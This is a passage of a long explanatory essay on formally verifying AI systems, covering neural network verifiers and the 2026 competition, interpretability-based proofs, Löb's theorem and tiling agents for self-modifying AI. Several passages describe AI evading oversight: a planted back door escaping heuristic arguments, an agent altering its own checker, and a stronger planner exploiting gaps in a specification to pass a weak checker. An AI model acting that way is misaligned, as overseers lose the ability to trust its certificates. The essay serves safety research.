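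So some kinds of self-modification are unpredictable even when they start from a system known to be safe. But the agent with the permitted list is a counterexample to the preprint's strongest claim, which is that a safety certificate can last only if the system eventually stops changing what it computes, and that such a system is no longer general. Suppose an update can replace the planner with any program but can't change the list or the code that enforces it. The original agent never acts off the list, and each update preserves this, so by induction no later version does either. The certificate therefore remains valid even if the agent's behaviour keeps changing forever.

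Gumbau Mezquita concedes, when discussing practical safeguards, that the theorem may not apply if designers allow only a small, fixed set of changes, "at the cost of sacrificing some self-improvement capacity". In the counterexample, the agent loses only the ability to change its list. For a superhuman agent with many kinds of action, the hard parts would be writing an adequate list and making sure that nothing could alter it.

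A system that has stopped changing in his sense can still be general. Hibbard's agents take the whole history of their actions and observations as input. Such a fixed program can learn a new language and use it the next day, while the function from histories to actions stays the same. Its developers would have one program to verify, though this might be very difficult for a program that can learn so much.

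Another theorem in the preprint concerns a tower of supervisors, in which a second AI checks the first, a third checks the second, and so on. Gumbau Mezquita argues that the tower always has an unverified AI at the top. He assumes that every supervisor is a general AI that modifies itself in ways that could damage it, because a weaker supervisor would see only part of what the supervised system does. This worry is reasonable when one AI judges another by watching it. But a program that checks proofs can be far simpler than the AI that wrote them and doesn't need to modify itself, so the tower could end with a small checker that people have inspected.

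The last of his main results is about testing. Suppose that at stage *t* the tests cover every input from 0 to *t*. An evolving system could behave well on exactly those inputs and badly on all the others, and so pass every test at every stage without ever being safe. This is a fair warning against certificates based on tests alone. However, Gumbau Mezquita extends it to every verifier that finishes in a finite time, arguing that none can inspect an infinite number of behaviours. A verifier can analyse the program instead, which is how the dispenser's proof covered every possible dose.

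## Verifying learned systems

The dispenser's proof could cover every dose because a person had written the three lines of logic for a purpose. Hibbard's 2014 argument also concerned a design whose main parts people would write, though some of them would learn. Today's most capable AI systems are neural networks, and nobody writes the rules they follow. Engineers choose an architecture and a training procedure, and training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, until the network performs well on examples.

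The program that runs a network can be short, since it mostly repeats multiplications and additions, and engineers could verify it much as they verified the seL4 kernel. But that proof would show only that the computer runs the network correctly. The complexity that affects the network's conduct is in its parameters, and it differs from the kind Hibbard described. A mistyped minus sign is an error because it departs from the programmer's design, but no single parameter has an intended value. People can therefore find errors only in the network's behaviour, and they need a specification to recognise them.

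A trained network has no design, so it also has no ready-made invariants. The seL4 team could supply more than 150 because they knew how the kernel was supposed to work. For a trained network, someone has to recover that knowledge from the parameters, or the verifier has to work without it.

### Carrying bounds through a network

Most network verifiers take a region of possible inputs and try to prove that the output satisfies some inequality everywhere in that region.

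Suppose a tiny network sets the bedside dispenser's dose from two sensor readings, *x* and *y*, each scaled to lie between −1 and 1. It has two rectified units. A rectified unit, or ReLU, computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. In this network:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x* + *y*)

*h*₂ = ReLU(*x* − *y*)

dose = *h*₁ + *h*₂

We want to prove that the dose never exceeds 2.5 milligrams. The simplest method calculates a range of possible values at each layer from the ranges at the layer before. Both *x* + *y* and *x* − *y* lie between −2 and 2, so each unit's output lies between 0 and 2, and the dose lies between 0 and 4. This range is correct but too wide to prove the property. The first unit reaches 2 only when *y* = 1 and the second only when *y* = −1, but the method ignores the fact that both units receive the same *y*.

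The ranges also get looser from layer to layer. If a later unit computed ReLU(dose − 2), its output would always be 0, as the full analysis below shows, but its calculated range would extend to 2.

A better method replaces each unit with a straight line that is never below it. For any *t* between −2 and 2, ReLU(*t*) is at most *t*/2 + 1. The dose is therefore at most

(*x* + *y*)/2 + 1 + (*x* − *y*)/2 + 1 = *x* + 2,

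which is at most 3. The two *y* terms cancel, so the method no longer pretends that *y* can have two values at once. But 3 is still above 2.5.

To finish the proof, we split the problem according to which units are on, meaning that their sum is positive.

| First unit | Second unit | Dose | Largest it could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 2*x* | 2 |
| On | Off | *x* + *y* | 2 |
| Off | On | *x* − *y* | 2 |
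| Off | Off | 0 | 0 |

The dose never exceeds 2, so the property holds. Within each case the network is just a linear formula, which is easy to bound.

*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes how splitting on one unit produces two new problems, one for each of its states. Each further unit can double the total, so a network with 300 units could need 2^300 cases, about 2 × 10^90. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that early solvers scaled badly because they might have to consider every combination of states.

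A good verifier avoids most of the cases by splitting one unit at a time and computing new bounds after each split. In the example, if the first unit is off, the dose equals *h*₂ and can't exceed 2, so the verifier doesn't need to split the second unit and checks three cases instead of four. In a large network, many units also stay on, or stay off, throughout the region, and these don't need splitting.

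### How hard the worst cases are

In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues presented a solver that puts off splitting the problem into cases for as long as possible. They tested it on ACAS Xu, a prototype system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions, and found that it could analyse networks ten times larger than existing methods could. They also proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but nobody knows a method that always finds a counterexample quickly if there is one, and most computer scientists think no such method exists.

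We can see why by turning a logic puzzle into a network. Let the inputs *a*, *b* and *c* each be 1 for true or 0 for false, and suppose one of the puzzle's conditions is "*a* or *b* or not *c*". The unit ReLU(*c* − *a* − *b*) outputs 1 if this condition is false and 0 if it is true. If each condition has a unit like this, the sum of the outputs is the number of false conditions. The property "the sum is always at least 1" then holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A few extra units detect inputs strictly between 0 and 1, so that the property can exclude them. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could therefore quickly decide whether any puzzle of this kind has a solution, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

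Transformers, the networks behind language models, can be even harder to verify. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) studied a simplified class in which each step of attention, the operation by which a transformer draws on earlier text, selects a single position. They showed that deciding whether any text would make a given transformer of this kind output "accept" is EXPSPACE-complete. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm can solve every case of this problem in less than doubly exponential time.

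A small transformer can check a very long text against a strict pattern. In one example, the text must list all sixteen four-digit binary numbers in order, with a symbol after each, and only certain symbols may follow one another. Extensions of this idea let a transformer count up to 2^(2^*N*) while its size grows only polynomially with *N*. For *N* = 8, that number is about 10^77. The shortest text that a transformer accepts may therefore be far too long to write down, let alone find by testing.

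If "accept" means "give a forbidden answer", this result suggests that it would be hard to prove anything about a language model, though a real model reads only a limited length of text. Anyone who claims that a text within the limit triggers the forbidden answer can show it by running the model on that text, so the question of whether such a text exists is in NP again. The limit removes the doubly exponential cases but leaves the difficulty that Katz and colleagues found.

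*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) applies results like these to alignment. For any alignment property that some systems have and others lack, deciding whether a system has it over all possible inputs is NP-hard for feed-forward networks, in which information passes through the layers once. The question is undecidable for architectures that can run any program, for the same reasons that apply to programs generally.

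As Großmann accepts, these results don't make every restricted system hard to verify, and there is good evidence that many aren't. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the winning program settled all 100 networks built from logic puzzles with up to 100 variables within the time limit. Verifying the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 units each, originally took anything from seconds to days, and some attempts never finished. In 2026 the winner settled all 186 questions about them within 116 seconds each.

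As with undecidability, a developer whose network defeats the verifier can train a different one, provided the replacement is good enough at its job.

### The 2026 competition

The competition gives every tool the same questions and similarly priced hardware. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) covers 8 teams and 25 sets of questions. The 2026 competition was larger, with 13 tools and 30 sets. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds like those in the example with case splitting, and runs on graphics processors.

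In the main track it settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions, or 94 per cent. It proved 1,982 properties, or 59 per cent of the total, and refuted 1,182 by finding counterexamples.

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice | 13,000 | The advice meets a stated condition for a range of aircraft positions and speeds. | 139 | 47 | 0 |
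| Power-grid planning | 4,000–680,000 | The plan nearly satisfies the grid's physical and safety limits. | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Large photo classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | Changing some pixels doesn't change the label. | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small photo classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | Small changes to all pixels don't change the label. | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic-sign readers | 0.9–1.8 million | Small changes to all pixels don't change the label. | 0 | 36 | 9 |
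| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Small changes to all pixels don't change the label. | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest network was among the easiest, partly because some of its questions allowed only a single pixel to change. The transformers were tiny, with two or three layers, and their designers had replaced one standard component to make them easier to verify. The winner still failed on 77 of 200 images, though these were harder than average because the designers had removed those that a simple method could already handle. Attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, which makes it harder to bound than a rectified linear unit.

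Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, but this result needs confirmation. The competition accepts a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, and the designers had removed the images for which they could find a counterexample. Elsewhere ACT received ten penalties for wrong answers or missing counterexamples.

Language models are far bigger. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as the largest network in the competition and over two million times as many as the vision transformers. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, an open model from 2025, has about a trillion. These ratios overstate the gap if a future method scales well, but they give no reason to expect that present methods will work on models this large.

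Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify. The proposer of one set of questions trained networks to recognise small photographs in ten categories even if someone altered every pixel slightly. When training allowed for changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range, a standard-width network labelled 84 per cent of test images correctly, and the verifier could prove 66 per cent both correct and robust. When training allowed for changes of up to 8/255, these figures fell to 57 and 35 per cent. A developer who wanted a provable superhuman agent might face the same trade-off between performance and the strength of the guarantee, which competitors who didn't want a proof would avoid.

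### Trusting the verifier

Eight of the thirteen tools received at least one penalty. The winner received one, and most went to a single new tool with a late bug. Still, a tool that reports that a property holds normally gives no formal proof that a small, separate program could check. Ladner and colleagues list requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal. Many of the tools also model the network with exact real numbers, but computers round them, so a property that holds by a tiny margin in the analysis might fail on the machine.

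Checkable proofs will matter more as AI writes more of the verifiers. Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, settled 3,108 questions without a penalty. Its developers built it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. This is encouraging evidence that AI can speed up verification research, but answering these test questions without a penalty doesn't prove that the verifier is correct.

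### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

The other approach is to recover the missing design. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the procedure a network has learned by studying its parameters. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues used such explanations to shorten proofs.

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" proves lower bounds on the accuracy of one-layer transformers with no rectified units. The the networks' task is Max-of-*K*, which means reading *K* numbers and reporting the largest, and accuracy is the share of inputs a network gets right. Running the network on every input gives the exact figure, but the work grows quickly with *K*. If there are 64 possible numbers and *K* is 4, there are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, sequences.

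Suppose someone discovers that the network attends to the largest number and copies it to the output. In an idealised version, the proof then has to check only two things. The first is that the network gives more attention to the larger number in each of the 64 × 63/2 = 2,016 possible pairs. The second is that whichever number it attends to gets the highest of the 64 output scores, which takes 64 × 64 = 4,096 comparisons. About 6,000 small checks then replace 16.8 million runs. In a real network, some attention also goes to the smaller numbers, and the proof has to allow for the errors this could cause.

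Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that understanding a network shortens proofs about it. They also found that the tightness of the bound could be used to judge how faithful an explanation was. If an explanation leaves out something important, the proof must assume the worst about it, and the guaranteed accuracy falls. But they could do little to shorten the part of the proof about copying, and they learned nothing fundamentally new about the network from the proofs.

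*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites later work on the method by Wu, Jaburi and their colleagues, and presents the method mainly as a way of grading explanations. A good explanation yields a tight bound from a proof that takes little computation. This helps researchers who want to understand networks, but it is a more modest aim than certifying a deployed system. A bound on accuracy also applies only to the average over a chosen set of inputs. A proof that a network is right 99 per cent of the time doesn't establish what it does in the other 1 per cent, where a forbidden act would be.

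### Heuristic arguments

Gross and colleagues identified the build-up of "structureless errors" as the main obstacle. These are the small leftovers in a network's parameters that no explanation accounts for. Suppose the right answer scores 5 points higher than the next-best answer, and 100 leftovers can each raise or lower this lead by 0.1 points. A proof must allow for all of them lowering it, by 10 points in total, so it can't guarantee the right answer. But if each leftover is equally likely to raise or lower the lead, independently of the others, the total shift will usually be about 1 point, and the chance that it wipes out the lead is only about 3 in 10 million.

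The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies the theory of alignment, has tried to make this kind of reasoning systematic through what it calls heuristic arguments. These arguments start from a presumption of independence, so without evidence of a connection between two quantities *X* and *Y*, researchers estimate the average of their product as the product of their averages. If someone later notices a connection, they add it to the argument and revise the estimate. New facts can therefore overturn a heuristic argument, but not a valid proof from true premises.

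A heuristic argument is weaker than a proof, though possibly much easier to obtain for a large network. It could also be stronger than testing, because it uses the network's parameters and might reveal a danger that no test has triggered. Its weak point is the presumption that effects are independent unless a connection between them has been found. Someone who plants a back door in a network chooses parameters whose effects combine on a secret input, and training might produce something similar by accident. An argument that misses the connection will greatly underestimate the risk.

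When the centre set out the idea in 2022, it left open whether a general method for producing and revising such estimates exists. In 2024, Gross and colleagues mentioned heuristic guarantees only as a possible next step, even for their toy transformers.

### From small input changes to ethics

Robustness to small input changes falls far short of any ethical property. Each verification question about a small photo classifier concerns one photograph and slightly altered versions of it, so a proof about a hundred photographs does not extend to the next one. Stability also does not imply good judgement, since a network that gives every picture the same label is perfectly stable.

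When a system processes language, keeping its answer stable under small changes to the input can be dangerous. "Give 5 mg" and "Give 50 mg" differ by one character, and a dispenser that treated them alike could kill someone. Two sentences with hardly a word in common, on the other hand, may mean the same thing. People therefore have to judge meaning to decide which changes should not affect the answer, and the proof depends on their judgement just as a proof about labelled actions depends on the labels.

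Verifiers can check properties other than robustness, as the power-grid questions show, but in that case the engineers could write the grid's limits as equations. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) suggests avoiding verification by running a "judge function" beside the network to block bad outputs, but concedes that defining the judge is the main difficulty.

One set of questions in the competition comes closer to ethics, because its designers were concerned with harmful medical advice and with chatbots that should admit to being machines when asked. They took sentences, such as a user's question about whether the chatbot is human, and generated rewordings with the same meaning. A language model turned each version into a list of 30 numbers. The designers then drew the smallest 30-dimensional box containing all the versions of a sentence, and asked whether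 a small classifier gave every point in the box the correct label.

The winner settled all 1,080 of these questions, proving 418 and refuting 662. Some refutations may not reveal a real failure, because a point in the box may not correspond to any sentence. The proofs may also miss rewordings that nobody generated, since these can fall outside the box. The classifiers have about 4,000 parameters each, and the proofs don't cover the language model that produces their inputs. Even a flawless proof would show only that the classifier recognises the question, so the chatbot could still answer that it is human.

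## Agents that outthink their verifiers or rewrite themselves

The verification competition used problems whose correct answers a person could recognise. For example, anyone can see when a network has mistaken a stop sign for a speed limit sign. A superhuman agent will sometimes choose actions that nobody can evaluate, and it may also replace the program that people verified.

### Moves that nobody can foresee

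Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, begin with how engineers make ordinary machines safe. The designers of a nuclear reactor imagine specific failures, such as a failed valve, and make each one harmless. IBM's programmers couldn't work this way on Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. They would have had to store a good move for every position, and there are far too many positions. A table of moves that the programmers thought good would also have played no better than they did, so it would have lost to Kasparov.

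Anyone who could foresee a stronger player's every move could play those moves and be just as strong. To build a superhuman chess player, Deep Blue's programmers therefore had to give up predicting its moves. They still had good reason to believe that its moves would tend to lead towards a win, but in the 1997 match it won only two games, lost one and drew three.

People can still predict a good deal about such a program. Deep Blue would never move a rook diagonally, and someone could have proved this from the part of the program that lists legal moves, without predicting any of its choices. The bedside dispenser's dose limit is the same kind of property. So superhuman ability doesn't by itself prevent proofs about acts, but it does when nobody can write the property as a rule about acts. Bostrom and Yudkowsky suspect that good conduct across many fields is like this. They compare it with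 the millions of things people do to feed themselves, which share a result but have no short description that covers them all.

The designers then have to specify something like "take acts whose consequences don't harm people". A system can be designed to meet this specification only if it can work out the consequences of its acts. Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude that we must verify what the system is trying to do, because we can't verify its behaviour in every situation it will meet. They admit that this sounds unconvincing, like an engineer promising that a plane is very safe without knowing how it will fly. But they find it hard to see what other guarantee is possible for a general intelligence facing problems that nobody foresaw.

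MIRI suggested that Yudkowsky probably used "provable" in a similar sense, to refer to proofs about the AI's internal structure rather than its effects on the physical world.

### What a proof about goals covers

A chess program might look a few moves ahead and score each position it reaches as 1 for a win, 0 for an undecided game or −1 for a loss. It assumes that the opponent will reply as well as possible, so it prefers a move that leaves the game undecided whatever the opponent does to one that wins against a weak reply but loses against a strong one. An engineer could prove that in every position the program picks a legal move with the highest guaranteed score. The proof doesn't depend on any particular move, so it holds even if the program plays far better than the engineer.

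However, the proof doesn't show that the scores are right. A position scored as undecided may be lost a few moves past where the program stops searching. And if a programmer swaps the 1 and the −1, the theorem about comparing scores is still true, but the program favors moves that lead to a loss. To catch the mistake, someone has to read the scoring rule and know what counts as winning.

A proof about an agent's goals removes the need to foresee its acts, but it still requires a specification of those goals and a model of the environment. Both are easy to provide in chess, because the rules define a win in a few lines and specify exactly what each move does to the board. Both are harder to provide for an ethical agent, because its scoring rule would have to express an ethical property and its predictions would come from an approximate model of the world. If the agent is a trained network,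 there may be no scoring rule to read, so the verifier would first have to find whatever serves that function among the parameters.

Strong search also makes errors in the model more dangerous. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), a research agenda for MIRI, describes an experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary program to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. The program used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It couldn't have found this solution in a simulation that contained only the features its designers thought relevant, and a proof based on such a simulation wouldn't have covered it.

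### Checking a proof is easier than finding one

At a mathematical meeting in 1903, Frank Nelson Cole showed without speaking that 2^67 − 1 isn't prime, by multiplying 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 on the blackboard. He reportedly said later that finding the two factors had taken him three years of Sundays, but anyone in the audience could check them in minutes.

Formal proofs are also much harder to find than to check. A checker compares each line with the rules, so a proof of a thousand lines takes about a thousand small checks. If the prover had ten plausible options at every line, it faced 10^1000 possible sequences. A weak checker can therefore verify a proof from a much stronger prover. This is the best reply to the Deep Blue argument, because the checker only has to examine the proof for the agent's plan before the agent acts, as Omohundro's gatekeeper would, and doesn't need to foresee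 the plan.

The advantage disappears when a true statement has no short proof. Suppose a chess computer reports that it can force checkmate, and the opponent has 30 legal replies at each turn. We can check a mate in three by going through every reply, which takes 30² = 900 lines of play. A mate in ten takes 30⁹, or about 20 trillion. The result may well be correct, but nobody can confirm it without a shorter argument, and there may not be one. Much of a superhuman agent's skill could be of this kind, and the agent couldn't use that skill if it had to prove everything.

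Checking a proof also doesn't help people understand the theorem. Suppose an AI proposes a new way of prescribing drugs in a hospital and supplies a machine-checked proof that the plan never lowers patients' expected welfare, as defined in a 40,000-page annex. The proof checker can process the annex easily, but the doctors know only that the plan satisfies a definition they haven't understood, and they know even less if the AI also wrote that definition.

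They could insist on a specification short enough to read, but it would have more gaps. A stronger planner considers more plans, so it is more likely to find one of those gaps, just as the sales assistant with a hundred manipulative drafts would probably find one that the labelling software missed. Its proof that the plan meets the specification would still be valid. A weak checker can therefore check proofs from a much stronger prover, but checking proofs faster doesn't help people who can't tell whether the specification is adequate.

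### Approving a successor in advance

An agent that designs a smarter successor is in the same position as the people who designed the agent. In a 2008 post that MIRI quotes, Yudkowsky wrote that the only way he could see to aim accurately enough at a friendly AI was to build a mind whose changes to itself were provably correct, or at least provably not catastrophic.

Soares and Fallenstein compare a military drone with an AI general that runs a whole war. People could use today's verification methods to make sure the drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but the general has far more freedom and will think of strategies that nobody expected. Similarly, an agent that builds a smarter successor can't approve it by working out what the successor would do in every situation, because if the agent could do that, the successor wouldn't be smarter. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this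 the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict minds smarter than their own.

The alternative is to reason about the successor in general terms, which researchers call Vingean reflection. The Alignment Forum entry *Vingean reflection* recommends that an agent mention its successor's actions only inside quantifiers. The agent should try to prove "for every act, if my successor takes it, it is safe" rather than "my successor will take this specific action".

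Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for an agent that could do this with formal proofs in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent tiles if it is willing to build a successor with the same essential properties, which will build another, and so on, as identical tiles cover a floor. In a simplified version of their agent, *T* is a formal system that includes arithmetic, and □φ means "*T* proves φ". The agent takes an act only if it has found a proof in *T* that the act is safe. (In the original, it needs a proof that the act leads to its goal.)

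The trouble starts when this agent considers building a successor that follows the same rule on a faster computer.

1. Building the successor is an act, so the agent needs a proof in *T* that it is safe.
2. The agent can't list what the successor will do. It knows only that the successor will take an act *b* if it has found a proof in *T* that *b* is safe, so □(*b* is safe) holds for every act the successor takes.
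3. To conclude that the successor's acts really are safe, the agent has to prove □(*b* is safe) → (*b* is safe) for every *b*.
4. By Löb's theorem, *T* can prove this for a particular act only if it already proves that the act is safe.

Let *b* be the action of giving ten times the safe dose. If *T* is sound, it has no proof that *b* is safe, so the successor would never do it. But the agent can't prove in *T* that no such proof exists. Doing so would prove that *T* is consistent, since an inconsistent system proves everything, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules that out. The agent therefore has to reject the successor, even if it is an exact copy of the agent. The agent has the same difficulty approving its own operation tomorrow.

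### Why a system can't vouch for itself

Martin Löb's 1955 theorem states that if *T* proves □φ → φ, then *T* proves φ. The proof uses three facts about any ordinary formal system that includes arithmetic.

- (a) If *T* proves *X*, then *T* also proves □*X*.
- (b) *T* proves □(*X* → *Y*) → (□*X* → □*Y*).
- (c) *T* proves □*X* → □□*X*.

Gödel's method for building self-referring sentences gives a sentence *S* that *T* proves equivalent to □*S* → φ. In words, *S* amounts to "if *T* proves this sentence, then φ". Now assume that *T* proves □φ → φ.

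1. From the equivalence, *T* proves *S* → (□*S* → φ).
2. By (a) and (b), *T* proves □*S* → (□□*S* → □φ).
3. By (c), *T* proves □*S* → □□*S*, so it proves □*S* → □φ.
4. By the assumption, *T* proves □*S* → φ.
5. This is the statement equivalent to *S*, so *T* proves *S*.
6. By (a), *T* proves □*S*.
7. From steps 4 and 6, *T* proves φ.

The argument works for any φ. If φ is "ten times the safe dose is safe", a system that proves that it is reliable about φ also proves that the overdose is safe. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case where φ is a contradiction.

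### Trusting only weaker successors

The obvious repair is to let each agent trust a slightly weaker system than its own. Given a system *T*₀, let *T*₁ be *T*₀ plus axioms stating that whatever *T*₀ proves about safety is true, let *T*₂ be *T*₁ plus the same axioms about *T*₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in *T*₃ can approve a successor that reasons in *T*₂, because its axioms let it infer "*b* is safe" from "*T*₂ proves that *b* is safe". That successor can approve one that uses *T*₁, which can approve one that uses *T*₀, but the last agent can't approve any successor of this kind.

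The line of agents loses some logical strength with every rewrite, so it must eventually stop. Two agents that both use *T*₃ can't approve each other, even if they are identical. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff were looking for an agent that could accept an equal, so they considered this only a partial solution.

The countdown hardly seems to matter in practice. The designers could begin at level 10^100, which takes only a few more symbols to write down than level 3. An agent that rewrote itself a billion times a second for ten billion years would use up about 3 × 10^26 levels. Anyone who believes that *T*₀ is sound has no reason to doubt the higher systems. At each step the agent loses the ability to prove certain statements about proof systems, which a hospital dispenser will never need to do.

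Another partial solution, parametric polymorphism, hides the countdown by adding to the system a constant κ, a whole number whose value no axiom fixes. Each agent accepts its successor's proofs after replacing κ with κ − 1, so every generation can use the same axioms. However, the agent can prove only that things will go well for κ steps, not that they always will.

### Approving acts one at a time

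Löb's theorem only prevents an agent from approving proofs it hasn't seen. Once the successor has a proof that a particular act is safe, any agent that uses *T* can repeat the proof and reach the same conclusion. If a fixed checker examines every proof before the successor acts, no part of the system has to prove that *T* is reliable in general.

The designers can also change what the agent has to prove. Instead of "every act my successor takes is safe", they could ask for "every act my successor takes has a proof in *T* that it is safe". The agent can establish this by reading the successor's program. The people outside believe that *T* is sound, so they can infer that the acts are safe.

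This gives up some flexibility, since the agent could never move to a better proof system and would refuse a clearly safer successor that followed another procedure. Still, it seems the most promising way around the obstacle to proving something about an agent that rewrites itself. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin makes a similar proposal for computer systems that inspect and modify themselves. Such systems have been hard to analyse because the meaning of a program can change while it runs. Amin argues that people can prove properties of the whole system if every modification has to carry a proof, and that progress in verification and language models makes this worth another look. The permitted list in the section on undecidability worked for the same reason, since updates could change the planner but not the code that enforced the list.

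All of this depends on the checker staying intact. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that traditional theories treat an agent as if it stood outside its environment. A real agent is part of the world it acts on, and can use only models small enough to fit inside that world. The checker is also part of that world, stored in a computer's memory, and a capable agent may find ways to change it that no proof covered.

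### The pump that nobody reports

If someone found a logic in which an agent could fully trust its equals, the agent could fall into what Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox. Imagine an agent that must eventually report a faulty pump, and may do anything as long as it can prove that the report will be sent. Tomorrow's agent will follow the same rule, so it will act only after proving that the report will be sent. Today's agent trusts this proof, concludes that the report will be sent, and waits. Tomorrow's agent reasons in the same way, as does every agent after it, so the report is never sent.

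Nobody ever reports the pump, although every agent had a proof that somebody would. The logic therefore proved something false, so a system that allows this much trust is unsound.

A deadline solves this example. If the report is due by Friday, Friday's agent can't leave it to a successor and must send it, so Thursday's agent can safely leave the job to Friday's. A prohibition such as "never exceed the safe dose" gives the agent nothing to postpone. The paradox mainly affects duties to act that have no deadline, such as a duty to correct a misunderstanding eventually, and designers could give many of these a time limit.

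### Probability in place of proof

Practical agents will mostly act on probabilities, but this may not free them from obstacles like Löb's theorem. Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that the theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, according to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025). Soares and Fallenstein replied to this sort of objection that many of the Gödelian obstacles carry over into early probabilistic logics.

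They can both be right, because self-reference can produce contradictions with probabilities too. Consider the sentence "this agent gives this sentence a probability below one half". If the agent gives it 0.4 and knows this, the sentence is true and should have probability 1. If the agent gives it 0.6 and knows this, the sentence is false and should have probability 0. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues showed that an agent can avoid such contradictions if it knows its own probabilities only to within a tiny margin. It can then give the sentence a probability of about one half without knowing whether the exact value is below one half. Their system shows that this is possible in principle, but no computer could run it.

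Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved and revises them as it computes. A computer could run it, but far too slowly for practical use. The probabilities are like prices in a betting market where a ticket on a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true. The prices must be good enough that no trader with an efficient strategy can win unlimited money while risking only a limited amount. A method that meets this standard comes to treat its own later probabilities as reliable. On the assumption that it will later give a statement a probability above 0.9, it already gives that statement a probability of roughly 0.9 or more.

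The proof-based agent couldn't have this kind of self-trust. But the guarantee applies only in the long run, and Demski and colleagues note that such a reasoner's early beliefs can be almost anything. The guarantee also covers beliefs rather than decisions. Demski worked with Martín Soto on extra conditions that would let a logical inductor make decisions, but he and his colleagues say that the resulting agent was not very good and that the work produced no tiling theorem.

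### The tiling theorems of 2025

*Understanding Trust* instead sketches proofs of tiling results for idealised agents that maximise expected utility. The agents use updateless decision theory, meaning they do whatever they would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation they were in.

In the simplest theorem, the agent chooses a complete plan for every situation at once. The main assumption, called fairness, is that a plan's value depends only on the agent's outward behavior. If a robot plans to alter its own circuits with a soldering iron, there is another plan in which it only pretends to do so and then behaves exactly as the altered robot would. The two plans are equally good, so the robot never strictly prefers to alter itself. Like Hibbard's Proposition 8.1, the theorem doesn't rule out changes that leave the agent equally well off. Demski and colleagues find it unsatisfying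 because an agent that decides everything in one calculation has no later decisions to trust.

They then consider an agent that makes one decision at a time and can fail to coordinate its own choices. Suppose an experimenter asks the agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, and asks again, telling it that this is the second time. The agent gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it presses red on the other occasion, the expected value of pressing red is 0.8 × $5 = $4, and that of pressing green is only 0.2 × $10 = $2. It may therefore press red both times and get $5 instead of $10. An agent like this has a reason to rewrite itself, so the theorem has to assume that such situations don't arise. Demski and colleagues admit that in their first attempt the agent trusts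 itself because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good.

In their best version, the agent knows its own decision rule but not which acts the rule will select, as the Vingean principle requires. Two of the other assumptions are very hard to satisfy.

- A self-modification can change the agent's response in only one situation, and it can't force any further self-modification. This leaves out an agent that makes itself a better designer and then redesigns itself again.
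- The agent's estimate of how well its later choice will turn out must be at least as high as if it already knew the best choice. Demski and colleagues compare this with knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

An undated research note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes the second assumption. If the agent's estimate can be too low by as much as ε, no self-modification looks more than ε better to it than staying unchanged. The error passes through the proof without growing, which is encouraging, since Tětek and colleagues had found that other errors can build up exponentially in agents that modify themselves. But the new bound covers only one decision, so an agent could lose 0.001 on each of a thousand modifications, or 1 in total. According to the note, tiling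 isn't guaranteed. The error would have to shrink towards zero as the agent learned, at the same rate for every available modification.

None of these theorems is about what the agent values, so at best they would show that it is steadfast in Goertzel's sense. Demski and colleagues recognize this limit. They think the question of when people can justifiably trust an AI's decisions is perhaps even more important than when one version of an AI can trust the next, and they would like tiling theorems to help answer both.

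### Who meets the obstacle

Hibbard proposed a logic that covers only finitely many objects. This avoids the theorem in its original form, because a finite agent can read only proofs up to some length and could in principle check every one of them for errors. But checking them one by one would take a huge amount of work. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10^170 strings of just 100 symbols, and useful proofs are much longer. Logicians know far shorter ways to show that no proof up to a given length ends in a contradiction, but the work still grows with that length. It is therefore possible for an agent to trust a successor that can use longer proofs, but doing so takes more work.

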